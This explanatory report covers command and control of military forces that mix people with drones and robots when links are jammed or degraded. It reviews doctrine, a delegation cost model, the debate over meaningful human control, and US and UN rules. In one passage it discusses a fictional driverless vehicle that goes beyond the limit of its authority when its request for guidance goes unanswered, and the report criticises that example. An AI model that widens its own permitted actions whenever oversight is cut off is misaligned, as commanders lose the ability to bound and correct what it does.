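# Command and control of mixed human and machine forces under degraded information

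## What commanding a mixed force with poor information involves

Command and control (C2) means deciding what a military force should do, passing the decision on, and watching events closely enough to adjust. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's basic manual on the subject, defines it as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over assigned forces. In a mixed force, people and partly autonomous machines carry out parts of the same mission. The machines might be small aircraft that look for the enemy, ground vehicles that carry water and ammunition, or weapons. Directing them depends largely on radio links, which in war often fail or carry old or false reports.

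The problem has grown as armed forces buy machines in bulk. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. The United States plans a four-star headquarters for such systems, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target for its initial operating capability is October 1, 2027. The mission statement Vincent quotes is mostly about building and sustaining unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. Directing those systems once messages stop arriving is a different problem, and parts of it are much older than the machines.

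### Who decides and who adjusts

Command and control are separate jobs. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US Army's research laboratory, describes command as making decisions and ordering action, with the authority and responsibility that go with it. It describes control as monitoring what follows and influencing it through direction and feedback. *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield* (Watling, 2023), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, distinguishes the two slightly differently. It defines command as forming a purpose and spreading it among the troops, and control as directing the plans that serve that purpose.

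Watling argues that control of weapons needs the shortest possible delay, while command of the whole force can tolerate long delays if the commander's picture of the situation is reasonably complete. An order to hold a bridge until dark is still useful an hour later, but a steering correction to a vehicle is useless after a few seconds. So as links get worse, a commander usually becomes unable to control weapons and vehicles well before becoming unable to command the force.

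In a mixed force, the commander sets the objective, the priorities and the acceptable risk, and either decides on the use of force or delegates that decision under rules. Platoon leaders choose how their people do the job. Operators give the machines tasks, and software handles some of the rest, such as keeping to a route. A single small drone can take three to six people to operate. CSIS describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission as having a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Under the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), personnel remain responsible for the AI they use, even when they hand tasks to it.

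Good links let commanders see every squad on a screen, which can tempt them to direct every squad. Watling thinks it would be disastrous if senior commanders did this. The Marine Corps Association's *A New View of C2 Systems* similarly criticises the Marines' own C2 systems for pushing the service towards centralisation and explicit control. A unit used to constant direction copes worse when that direction stops.

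### How information goes bad

In its doctrine, the U.S. Marine Corps treats uncertainty and time as the two problems that any C2 system must deal with. Waiting for one more report may reduce uncertainty, but it leaves less time.

The military usually calls poor links DDIL, short for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications. A denied link passes nothing. A degraded link passes messages slowly or with errors, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a limited one works but carries little. DDIL describes only the link, so it does not cover a false report that arrives over a good one. "Degraded information" is the wider term, and covers anything that reaches the commander late, incomplete, out of date or false, or not at all.

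Jamming is deliberate radio interference that drowns out a signal. A jammed unit's position reports stop and its video freezes, but its symbol normally stays on the map where it last reported, so the map looks more up to date than it is. Commanders can't tell from silence alone that a unit is being jammed, because terrain, distance, a flat battery, or the destruction of the radio and everyone near it can also cut the link. Jamming satellite navigation is worse, because a machine may then report a wrong position over a working link.

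A unit may also go quiet on purpose, so that the enemy cannot locate it by its transmissions. This leaves the same gap on the commander's map, but if the silence was planned, the commander knows why it began and when it should end, and has had a chance to give orders to cover it. Nissen and Gallup (2022), in *Art and Science of JADC2 Conceptualization from a Navy Perspective*, similarly separate anticipated from unanticipated losses when they analyse a naval task force that loses its satellite links. Watling doubts that hiding by silence has much of a future for land forces, and expects them to transmit continuously while keeping the signals hard to interpret.

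A delayed message can arrive intact but out of date. Nissen and Gallup call the effect of delay on a headquarters "battle rhythm dilation." Reports come in less often, the gaps between chances to give orders lengthen in proportion, and different levels of command may end up on different cycles. The Army's field regulations of 1905, which its current manual quotes, instructed officers to avoid detailed orders when an order would take long to arrive, and to stress the objective instead. This was an early form of what armies now call mission command.

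Low bandwidth means a link can carry only a little data each second. A position report might need a hundred bytes, while one second of modest video needs more than a hundred thousand. A person or a program therefore has to choose what to send, and the commander sees only what is sent. Bandwidth can be low even without enemy action because, as Watling points out, fast, high-capacity radios draw more power than most front-line units can supply.

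When a link is intermittent, reports arrive in bursts and sometimes out of order. A map built from them mixes positions recorded at different times, and can show two platoons side by side even though they were never near each other.

All these faults produce stale data. Most displays show a unit as a dot even when its last report is old. A unit that moves at up to *v* could be anywhere within a distance *v* × *t* of its last reported position after a time *t*. For a platoon on foot at 3 kilometres an hour, that radius is 250 metres after five minutes and a kilometre after twenty, so the area in which it might be grows sixteenfold between those times.

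Watling identifies three problems that arise when the positions of friendly troops are unknown. Soldiers must spend time confirming that a movement is hostile before they fire. Commanders have to draw fixed boundaries between units, which create seams that an enemy can exploit. Soldiers who can no longer see their neighbours do not know how exposed they are or how much support they have.

Deception, by contrast, fills the commander's picture with false information. The enemy sets out decoys, imitates signals (spoofing) or feeds in false messages, and the commander sees no gap that might prompt a question. A coherent picture can also be wrong without any enemy deception. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in.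 Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. This is one officer's memory of one event seventeen years later, so it cannot show how common such errors are. It does show that agreement between reports is weaker evidence than it seems at the time, since a second observer who has heard the first may repeat the same mistake.

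### Degrees of human involvement

A person flying a model aircraft steers it continuously. Under supervisory control, the person instead sets a goal, lets the machine work towards it, and steps in when needed. This relies much less on the radio link, though the person still needs one to step in. CSIS calls the link a tether and notes that most current unmanned systems fall or drift off course when they lose it.

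How much the person has to do, and what happens when a link is lost, depend on how control is divided between person and machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, matches everyday terms such as "human in the loop" to the Pentagon's categories for weapons.

| Arrangement | Everyday term | Pentagon category | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
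| A person approves each action | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Approved actions may continue, but no new one can start |
| A person watches and can veto | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The machine may carry on with nobody able to stop it |
| The machine acts within limits that a person set beforehand | Human out of the loop | Autonomous | Nothing changes at first, but the limits grow out of date |

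Approval must be fairly specific. Under the Pentagon's directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of tank.

An operator can veto a machine's action only if the command arrives before the machine acts. In that time, the picture must reach the operator, the operator must judge it, and the command must travel back. With three seconds of delay each way and five seconds of thought, a veto takes eleven seconds, which is too slow to stop a machine that acts in ten.

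Limits set in advance usually concern time and place. The Department of Defense requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or obtain further input. If the link is down, it can only break off, so the person who set the limits before launch has in effect also decided whether the engagement continues.

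These categories are less firm than they look in a table. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. CSIS wants the term to cover software that selects targets and directs many drones at once, as well as the drones themselves. The definitions above come from the January 2023 text of the directive, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. The 2023 text does not apply to unarmed platforms, although the same three arrangements also describe a supply robot.

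### Judging the picture and the machine

A decision aid is software that fuses data, identifies objects or proposes options for a person to accept, change or reject. McDowell and colleagues describe but do not test a future aid that would generate and compare courses of action (candidate plans for reaching an objective) and revise them as reports came in. Staff would correct its proposals in ordinary language, and people would make the final choice.

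Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what it will probably do next. Sensemaking is building and revising an explanation from incomplete and conflicting signs. For example, a commander who knows that a platoon's symbol has not moved for ten minutes still needs sensemaking to work out whether the platoon has halted or the radio has failed.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a machine and how reliable the machine is under current conditions. Conditions matter because an aid that was accurate at noon may be poor by 12:20 if it stops receiving data. Automation bias is following a machine when it is wrong, or failing to act because it gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

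### Twenty minutes without most links

An invented example illustrates these terms. A company commander has three platoons and twelve unarmed robots, eight for reconnaissance and four for supply, and is moving to secure a river crossing. Two operators at the company headquarters supervise the robots. At 13:58 the commander orders 3rd Platoon to stop short of a ridge. At 14:00, before the commander receives an acknowledgement, most links fail. The voice link to 1st Platoon still works but keeps breaking up, and two reconnaissance robots occasionally get a short text message through. The other links return at 14:20.

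During those twenty minutes the commander no longer knows:

- where 2nd and 3rd Platoons are, to within about a kilometre by the end;
- whether either is fighting, has casualties or is short of ammunition;
- whether 3rd Platoon received the order to stop;
- whether the road that a robot's camera showed empty at 13:59 is still empty;
- whether the enemy caused the failure, and so whether an attack is coming.

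The robots have lost information too. They receive no new priorities and no updated positions for friendly troops, so a supply robot may drive to a place that 2nd Platoon has left. Most cannot send what their sensors detect to people or to each other. If the interference affects satellite navigation, their estimates of their own positions become unreliable. Any robot that needs approval for its next step will not get it, and will wait, turn back or continue according to its earlier instructions.

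Plenty can wait until 14:20, including the evening's resupply plan. Some decisions cannot:

- whether to fire on movement near the ridge, which may be 3rd Platoon;
- whether 1st Platoon should keep advancing with no word from its neighbours;
- how to treat and move anyone who is wounded;
- whether the reconnaissance robots should keep searching or return before their batteries run out;
- whether to send someone on foot to find the silent platoons.

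The commander will make only some of these decisions. Platoon leaders will make others without being able to ask the commander, and for most of the robots, the last human decision came before 14:00.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

A commander cannot rely on any single method of study to decide what to do. Theory can explain why one division of authority should hold up better than another when communications fail, and how people come to trust a machine or misread a scene. Experiments and surveys on machine advice can test when people follow a bad recommendation or reject a good one, and experiments over deliberately degraded links can measure how a given delay or dropout affects performance. Field trials with robot teams test how many machines one person can supervise outdoors, with real breakdowns. Command-post trials test whether decision aids help a staff plan faster or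 better. The record from Ukraine provides evidence of how forces respond to real jamming and an enemy that adapts. Investigations of wrong engagement decisions can reconstruct, sometimes minute by minute, what people knew when they fired, but they cannot show how often others had the same information and held fire.

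## Theories of command when messages do not get through

A commander who lacks information can try to get more of it or organise the force to need less. In *Command in War* (1985), a history of command from antiquity to the 1970s, the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld saw these as the only two responses. Getting more information takes more radios, more reports and a larger staff to read them, and today also software that fuses the reports. One way to need less is to simplify the task, as the Greeks did with the phalanx, a single block of men that required hardly any orders once it was moving. Another is to divide the task among units that can each manage largely on their own.

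Van Creveld favoured dividing the task, because a headquarters that depends on a steady flow of reports is helpless when they stop. On the Somme in 1916, British generals stayed near their telephones to receive news, but the lines ended at the British trenches, behind the attacking infantry. In Vietnam the links worked, but several levels of American commanders could circle in helicopters above one company's firefight, each asking the captain on the ground what was going on. Van Creveld chose these cases, and armies that delegated well often also had better-trained junior officers, so the history cannot isolate the effect of delegation.

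The book recommends placing decisions as low in the force as possible, giving small units what they need to act alone, and having headquarters seek information as well as wait for reports. In the invented river crossing, two operators at company headquarters supervise all twelve robots, so one set of failed links cuts off nearly every machine. If each platoon had its own operator and four robots, it would probably still control some of them after losing contact with the company, because the distances would be shorter. But each platoon would have one fewer soldier to fight, and the commander would find it harder to put all eight reconnaissance robots on one stretch of river.

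### Decision rights after a link fails

"Centralised" and "decentralised" are rough labels for command arrangements. In *Understanding Command and Control* (2006), David Alberts and Richard Hayes describe an arrangement by who holds the right to decide, who interacts with whom, and how widely information spreads. Real forces fall somewhere between two extremes. At one, a strict hierarchy, a few people decide, messages follow the chain of command, and most people know only their own part. At the other, which Alberts and Hayes call the edge, almost anyone may decide, talk to anyone and see what the others see.

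Jamming cuts interaction and information within seconds, but decision rights stay where the last order put them. A platoon leader may then need permission to cross a road but be unable to reach anyone who can give it, or a robot may have wide authority but rely on a map that is twenty minutes old. To avoid both problems, the commander has to plan before the operation how decision rights will shift when the links fail, based on the information each person or machine will still have.

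*Command Concepts* (1999), a study by Builder, Bankes and Nordin for the research organisation RAND, takes the idea of needing less information to its limit. Its ideal plan is so sound, and subordinates understand it so well, that the commander could leave before the battle without changing the result. No real plan meets this ideal, but it suggests a practical way to judge an order, by how long the commander could be absent before the order misled subordinates.

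### Mission command and command by negation

Militaries usually try to keep command working when messages do not get through by using mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it back some 150 years to the Prussian army. The paper follows Alberts and Hayes in dividing mission command into four functions: establishing intent, assigning roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander can finish the first three before anyone moves, so only monitoring needs a working link. This is a large part of why mission command suffers less than detailed direction when communications fail.

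Mission command requires subordinates who are competent to choose a method and have enough shared training to understand the intent as the commander meant it. Armies also differ on its principles. In a comparison by Hepworth and colleagues, mutual trust appears in the doctrine of NATO, Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada but not in New Zealand's, and only the Australian, American and Canadian lists include accepting risk. Two neighbouring units from different armies might therefore respond differently to the same loss of contact.

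Mission command also does little to coordinate neighbouring units. If 1st Platoon advances because the aim is to reach the river, and 3rd Platoon stays put because its last order was to stop, each has acted sensibly, but 1st Platoon now has an open flank.

The US Navy uses a related arrangement called command by negation. Subordinate commanders, such as the officer in charge of a task group's air defence, act on their own initiative under standing guidance and report what they are doing. The senior commander intervenes only to stop or change something. This saves messages and time, but because silence counts as consent, a subordinate whose radio is jammed cannot tell whether the senior commander approves or is trying to object.

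Requiring approval for each act reverses the default, so that silence means "stop." This prevents unwanted acts, but it also lets an enemy halt the force just by jamming its communications. Neither default suits every decision, so a commander might reasonably let silence mean "carry on" for a search and "stop" for opening fire. People can often work out for themselves which default applies, but a machine needs to be told before it leaves.

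### Giving intent to a machine

*Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent to use when jamming cuts them off. In US Army doctrine, intent includes key tasks, the "significant activities the force must perform." Corbett thinks these are the easiest part to turn into machine inputs because they are discrete and well defined. Some of the commander's information needs, such as which enemy equipment to look for, can also be loaded onto the drones before launch.

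In Corbett's fictional case, a ground unit sends small camera drones to look for listed equipment in listed areas. When jamming isolates them, they fall back on their key tasks and visit the areas in order. A drone that finds a match heads back towards the place where it lost its link, because the finding is useless until a person receives it. After it reports, a person gives it the same intent again or a new one. The drone never has to decide whether to use force. Corbett wrote that the techniques existed but no single military system yet combined them.

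For one of the unarmed reconnaissance robots at the river crossing, an order of this kind might look like this:

1. The goal is to find out whether enemy vehicles can reach the east end of the bridge before dark. This gives a result and leaves out the route, since a route is useless once something blocks it.
2. The priorities are to stay hidden first, report quickly second and save the battery third. A ranking alone is too crude, because the robot also needs to know how much delay is acceptable for a little more cover.
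3. The forbidden actions are entering the village, crossing the river and going into 3rd Platoon's area. No gain in speed or concealment can buy an exception.
4. The area is the ground between two named roads, and the time is from 14:00 to 15:00.
5. If the link drops for more than a minute, the robot finishes the stretch it is searching, goes back to the last place where it had a signal and tries to report. It does not stop in the open.
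6. Authority to search ends at 15:00, or earlier if the robot can no longer establish its own position. After that it may only return or hide.

The lines of the order can conflict. Suppose the robot's battery is low and the only route back runs through 3rd Platoon's area. The commander has to state in the order which line takes priority. Here it should probably be the ban on entering that area, because soldiers who do not expect the robot may shoot at it or give away their position.

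Each permission should have its own expiry time, because permissions go out of date at different rates. Suppose a supply robot may leave ammunition at 2nd Platoon's last reported position, and a delivery more than 500 metres from the platoon is useless. On foot, the platoon could be that far away after ten minutes. Unless the platoon has orders to stay where it is, permission to deliver there should lapse ten minutes after its last position report, even if the robot received its order only a minute ago. The robot's permission to drive home can last much longer.

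Hepworth and colleagues give a fuller invented example. A driverless ground vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander considers a fast, exposed route and a slow, well-hidden one, then chooses a partly covered track between them. The vehicle must put concealment before speed and must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time. Dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the travel time, and it reports this. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. Its request for guidance does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander receives the news and approves while the vehicle is still on the detour.

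The paper presents this as good initiative, and for a dying soldier it surely is. But the order did not specify what to do if the notification failed, or whether 5% was a point at which to report or the limit of the vehicle's authority. The story treats it as the limit and lets the vehicle relax it because the link has gone. As a general rule this would be dangerous, because an enemy with a jammer could widen what a machine was permitted to do. A safer order would specify in advance which limits the vehicle may relax when it gets no answer, and how far. For example, the delay could grow to 15%, but the vehicle could not enter a minefield at all.

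In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion essay for the trade publication Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose building the commander's intent into the software continuously. They argue that a request for approval just before a strike comes too late, because algorithms have by then positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human to choose from the options that remain. They would translate the commander's authority into constraints and weights that also shape all of the software's earlier choices.

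They describe the machine's activity as a spectrum, A(*f*). Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as intent, policy and long-term aims, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to priorities, acceptable risk and circumstances. Applying W(*f*) to A(*f*) gives S(*f*), the machine's actual behaviour. Once the weights are aboard, a drone could react to a sudden opening without a live link, and the low-frequency part of the spectrum would keep it on its mission.

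The essay is a sketch, with no trial, no worked mission and no method for measuring the frequency of a decision. Its notation is also inconsistent, since S(*f*) is the system's behaviour in the text and a set of supervisory constraints in the figure. Weights are unsuited to prohibitions, because enough weight on the other side can override them. Prohibitions have to be hard constraints, which the proposal also allows. The essay's most useful point is probably that, by the time a link fails, the commander's influence depends on choices someone already made while configuring the machine.

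### How much of the intent fits in writing

Searching listed areas for listed objects is about the easiest case, and Corbett accepts that some key tasks are difficult to turn into instructions for a machine. "Keep the villagers on our side" is an ordinary statement of intent, but it is hard to see what list of tasks would capture it.

Commanders cannot write a rule for every situation, even in a simple mission. If only ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the bridge stands and whether the road is clear, there are 1,024 possible situations. Priorities and prohibitions reduce the number of rules needed because each covers many situations. But whoever writes them has to imagine the mission beforehand, and intent is meant to cover the situations that nobody imagined.

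People fill the gaps in orders from common experience. A sergeant ordered to stop the enemy from using a bridge until the company has crossed it knows that blowing it up is a poor solution. Language models can supply much of this background too, so understanding the words of an order is no longer the main obstacle for machines. The vehicle in the hospital story, for example, takes a spoken order and then gives a back brief, repeating the mission and its main limits in its own words.

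With a machine, it is harder than with a human subordinate to know whether it will apply an order as the commander would in a case they have not discussed. Hepworth and colleagues point out that research on shared understanding measures only the human side, while the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined." People may also misread the machine. In the paper's hypothetical example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers decide that it has grown attached to the sergeant, but it does this because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data. If they believe their own explanation, they will predict the vehicle's behaviour wrongly as soon as the sergeant leaves.

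A back brief that only repeats the order would not expose either problem. The commander could instead ask what the robot will do in awkward cases, such as when the bridge is down, the village is on fire and nobody answers. Before a mission, staff could run many such cases in simulation and look for answers that surprise the commander. This would find only some misunderstandings. Experiments on how well people convey intent give some idea of how common misunderstandings are even between humans.

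A commander can probably write down enough of their intent for a narrow task in a small area over a short time. For broader tasks, the written intent will have gaps, so the limits on action have to be tight enough that a misreading does little damage.

### An illustration of when to delegate

How much damage is tolerable depends on the alternative, which is usually waiting for a person. In an example with invented numbers, a machine on the spot judges the situation correctly 85% of the time and misapplies the commander's intent 10% of the time. If these errors are independent and either one spoils the act, the machine succeeds in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of cases. The commander is right 90% of the time, but the delay reduces the value of a correct act to 70%.

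Let a prompt, correct act be worth 1, and let a wrong act cost *L*, whether it comes early or late. The average values are:

- 0.765 − 0.235*L* if the machine acts at once;
- (0.90 × 0.70) − 0.10*L* = 0.63 − 0.10*L* if the commander decides late.

The machine's advantage is 0.135 when *L* is zero and falls by 0.135 for each unit of *L*. Delegation is therefore better only when *L* is below 1, that is, when a wrong act does less harm than a correct one does good.

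| Cost of a wrong act (*L*) | Machine acts at once | Commander decides late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.23 |

Doing nothing is worth zero in this scheme, so at *L* = 4 it would be better to do nothing than to let the machine act.

A supply robot that picks the wrong road may delay its platoon by an hour, and *L* for that error could well be below 1. If the movement near the ridge is 3rd Platoon, the harm from firing on it would be many times the benefit of hitting an enemy patrol. The same commander should delegate the choice of road and keep the decision to fire. Many people would refuse to put some errors, such as killing civilians, on this scale, and those errors belong with the forbidden actions.

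The break-even point depends heavily on how often the machine misapplies intent. Cutting that rate from 10% to 5% raises the break-even point from 1 to about 1.9, and cutting it to zero raises the break-even point to 4.4. Delegating down a chain lowers the break-even point. Hepworth and colleagues envisage machines that split up a mission and pass the parts to other machines. If intent passes through two machines and each misapplies it 10% of the time, the success rate falls to about 69% and the break-even point to roughly 0.3.

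If delay halves the value of a correct act, delegation is better up to an *L* of about 2.3. The commander's 90% is also too high when the map is stale. At 80%, with the original delay, the machine does better at every *L* where either option is better than doing nothing.

The calculation treats each act as separate, so it overstates the case for delegating to a fleet. Eight robots with the same software and the same order may all make the same mistake in the same minute, while eight platoon leaders probably would not.

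### Whether AI favours the centre

AI could change almost every number in that example. Better machines on the spot favour delegation, while software that gives headquarters a clearer picture or speeds up its decisions favours central control.

The case for central control is that software can read every report from hundreds of units. No staff can do that, which is one reason for dividing a task. CSIS argues that Ukraine's drone force would be ungovernable without a common software layer that tracks drones and assigns tasks. A commander who has such a layer may well be tempted to use it to direct everyone, which is what worries Watling.

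Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, think that growing volumes of data are already pushing armies towards decentralisation. The Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* makes the argument with a scene from Ukraine, in which analysts at headquarters work through the whole battle while a soldier at the front sees only what is needed at that moment and requests a strike. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose captain analyses a large amount of live data from small drones, satellites and terrain models.

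Both scenes, however, depend on working communications, because the front-line soldier has to receive the filtered picture and the captain has to receive the satellite feed. They are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that AI will help a force that has lost its communications. They also illustrate what software makes possible rather than what armies do with it, and in Vietnam better communications moved decisions up the chain of command.

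Van Creveld's choice between gathering more information and needing less of it gives a better way to test the two claims. Software that fuses reports at headquarters adds information, while software aboard a robot reduces the need for messages. With good links, AI could push a force toward central or local control, depending on how commanders use it. As links fail, the headquarters software receives fewer reports and becomes less useful, but the robot's software keeps working and becomes relatively more valuable.

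Giving authority to a machine is different from giving it to a platoon leader, because the machine's priorities come from whoever configured it, often at a higher headquarters or in a company's offices. Annett and Giordano accept this, writing that authority moves from real-time decisions to the design of the conditions in which decisions occur. A force could therefore receive few messages from the centre and still be highly centralised, because every robot follows the centre's rules. Platoon leaders would have more discretion only if they could change the rules for the robots beside them.

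### Meaningful human control or meaningful human command

If machines act on such rules while nobody can reach them, it is debatable whether people still control them. "Meaningful human control" is a common standard in the debate over autonomous weapons, though it has no agreed definition. For Hepworth and colleagues it means that an operator directly oversees what a system does and can intervene. Drawing on earlier reviews, they list four common requirements:

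- the operator has the training and information to make sound decisions;
- the operator can intervene, and has enough time to do so;
- testing has shown that the system is predictable and reliable;
- someone is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

A lost link makes intervention impossible but leaves the other three largely intact. Hepworth and colleagues also object that constant supervision gives the enemy a link to attack and sacrifices the speed for which armies want autonomy. They add that armies normally assign responsibility through command rather than according to who was watching.

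They would therefore replace the standard with "meaningful human command." A commander first establishes that the machine is fit for the task, then gives it an intent and limits. The machine chooses the method, and the commander answers for the mission as for any other. The paper credits the term to Devitt (2023), who compared such instructions to the advance directives patients write for times when they cannot speak for themselves. The comparison suits a lost link because a patient's directive also has to cover situations the writer could only guess at.

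The evidence that machines are ready for this is thin. In 2020 Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, judged that machines could fully meet the principle of risk acceptance, gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, and ruled out mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues change the four mixed verdicts to "yes," with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They cite recent progress in AI, but much of their argument rests on the hospital story, a work of fiction in which the machine behaves well because they wrote it that way. The story is also about a rescue, while the dispute over control is mostly about weapons.

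The main reply is that if control is loosened, responsibility is lost. In a well-known version of this argument, *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that there may be nobody who can properly answer for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon, because it is unfair to blame people for acts they could neither predict nor control, and pointless to punish a machine. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand makes a political version of the argument, that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

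Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to a deployment. Investigators can therefore identify someone in that chain, but that person may not have had a fair chance of preventing what happened. The comparison with human subordinates is also inexact. A sergeant who goes beyond an order shares responsibility with the officer, but a vehicle that exceeds its limits cannot be held responsible, so all the responsibility falls on the commander, the designers and the people who certified it.

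In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to narrow the dispute. They consider a system under control if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands the system and its moral significance well enough to answer for the result. Neither condition needs a live link, so a machine could meet both through instructions it received before launch. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would then count as control. The remaining disagreement is about whether a commander can know enough, when delegating, about what the machine will do an hour later. This may often be possible for the supply robot, but it is much harder for a weapon searching an area where people come and go.

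### What the rules currently require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is still Pentagon directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "judgment" allows for a decision made before launch, which "control" might not.

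The directive has addressed lost links from the start. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, noted in 2012 that the original text listed degraded communications among the causes of failure that could lead to unintended engagements. The text also required that, if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This rule applies the "silence means stop" default to the choice of new targets.

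The 2023 version also requires that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to the entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI rules. Annett and Giordano complain that the directive calls for human involvement but gives no doctrine for achieving it.

The president's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable. According to CSIS, it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. When a link fails, the commander is still accountable despite losing most of the means to correct the system.

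Congress may put the existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without making it clearer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require such levels of judgment. NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe what that judgment would look like.

Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control." The new phrase adds "judgement," the term the United States prefers, and "context-appropriate" does not specify how much judgement or control a given weapon needs. A state could read the phrase as permitting instructions fixed before launch, or as ruling them out wherever civilians might be present.

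The phrase is not binding. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) describes the text sent to a Geneva conference in November 2026 as a possible basis for a future agreement. The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate," and that the states instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," whose legal status remains open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the outcome to both US and Russian opposition. Because any text will need consensus, either country can block stricter wording on human control.

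## Theories of sensemaking and trust in machines

Rules that call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" depend on the person judging being able to work out what is happening and how far to trust the machine. Psychologists studied both abilities long before current AI systems existed, mostly in pilots, firefighters, plant operators and military staff. Their theories describe fairly specifically what a commander loses when communication links fail.

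### How people work out what is happening

Situation awareness is probably the best known of these ideas. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives its three levels as perception, comprehension and projection. In the invented river crossing, the commander sees 3rd Platoon's symbol below the ridge (level one), takes it to mean that the platoon has stopped as ordered (level two), and expects to find it there at 14:20 (level three). If the symbol is ten minutes old, levels two and three depend on a position that may be out of date.

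Recognition-primed decision making describes how experienced people make decisions quickly. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fireground commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. The commanders recognised a situation as a familiar type, which gave them a sense of which goals were realistic, which cues mattered, what to expect next and what usually worked. They imagined carrying out the usual action, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem.

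In Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998), a fire lieutenant leads a crew into a house to fight what looks like a small kitchen fire. The living room is hotter than it should be and the fire is oddly quiet, so the lieutenant orders everyone out without quite knowing why. The floor soon collapses because the fire is in the basement. An operator watching the same room through a robot's compressed video would probably have had neither cue.

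Klein's later data/frame model also covers situations that match no familiar type. A frame is an explanation that organises the facts, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* describes sensemaking as work in both directions, in which people fit data to a frame and also fit a frame to the data. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, the report of a three-year project for the US Army, divide this work into six activities, which can come in almost any order:

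- Seeking a frame. One or two striking facts, called anchors, suggest an explanation.
- Elaborating the frame. The person looks for more data that the explanation makes relevant, and infers what is missing.
- Questioning the frame. Something does not fit.
- Preserving the frame. The person explains the misfit away.
- Comparing frames. The person looks for evidence that would separate two or more explanations.
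- Reframing. A new explanation replaces the old one, and facts that the person had discarded may start to matter.

Preserving a frame is often sensible, since a single odd report may well be a mistake. But it is also risky, because each explanation for a report that does not fit makes the next explanation easier to accept.

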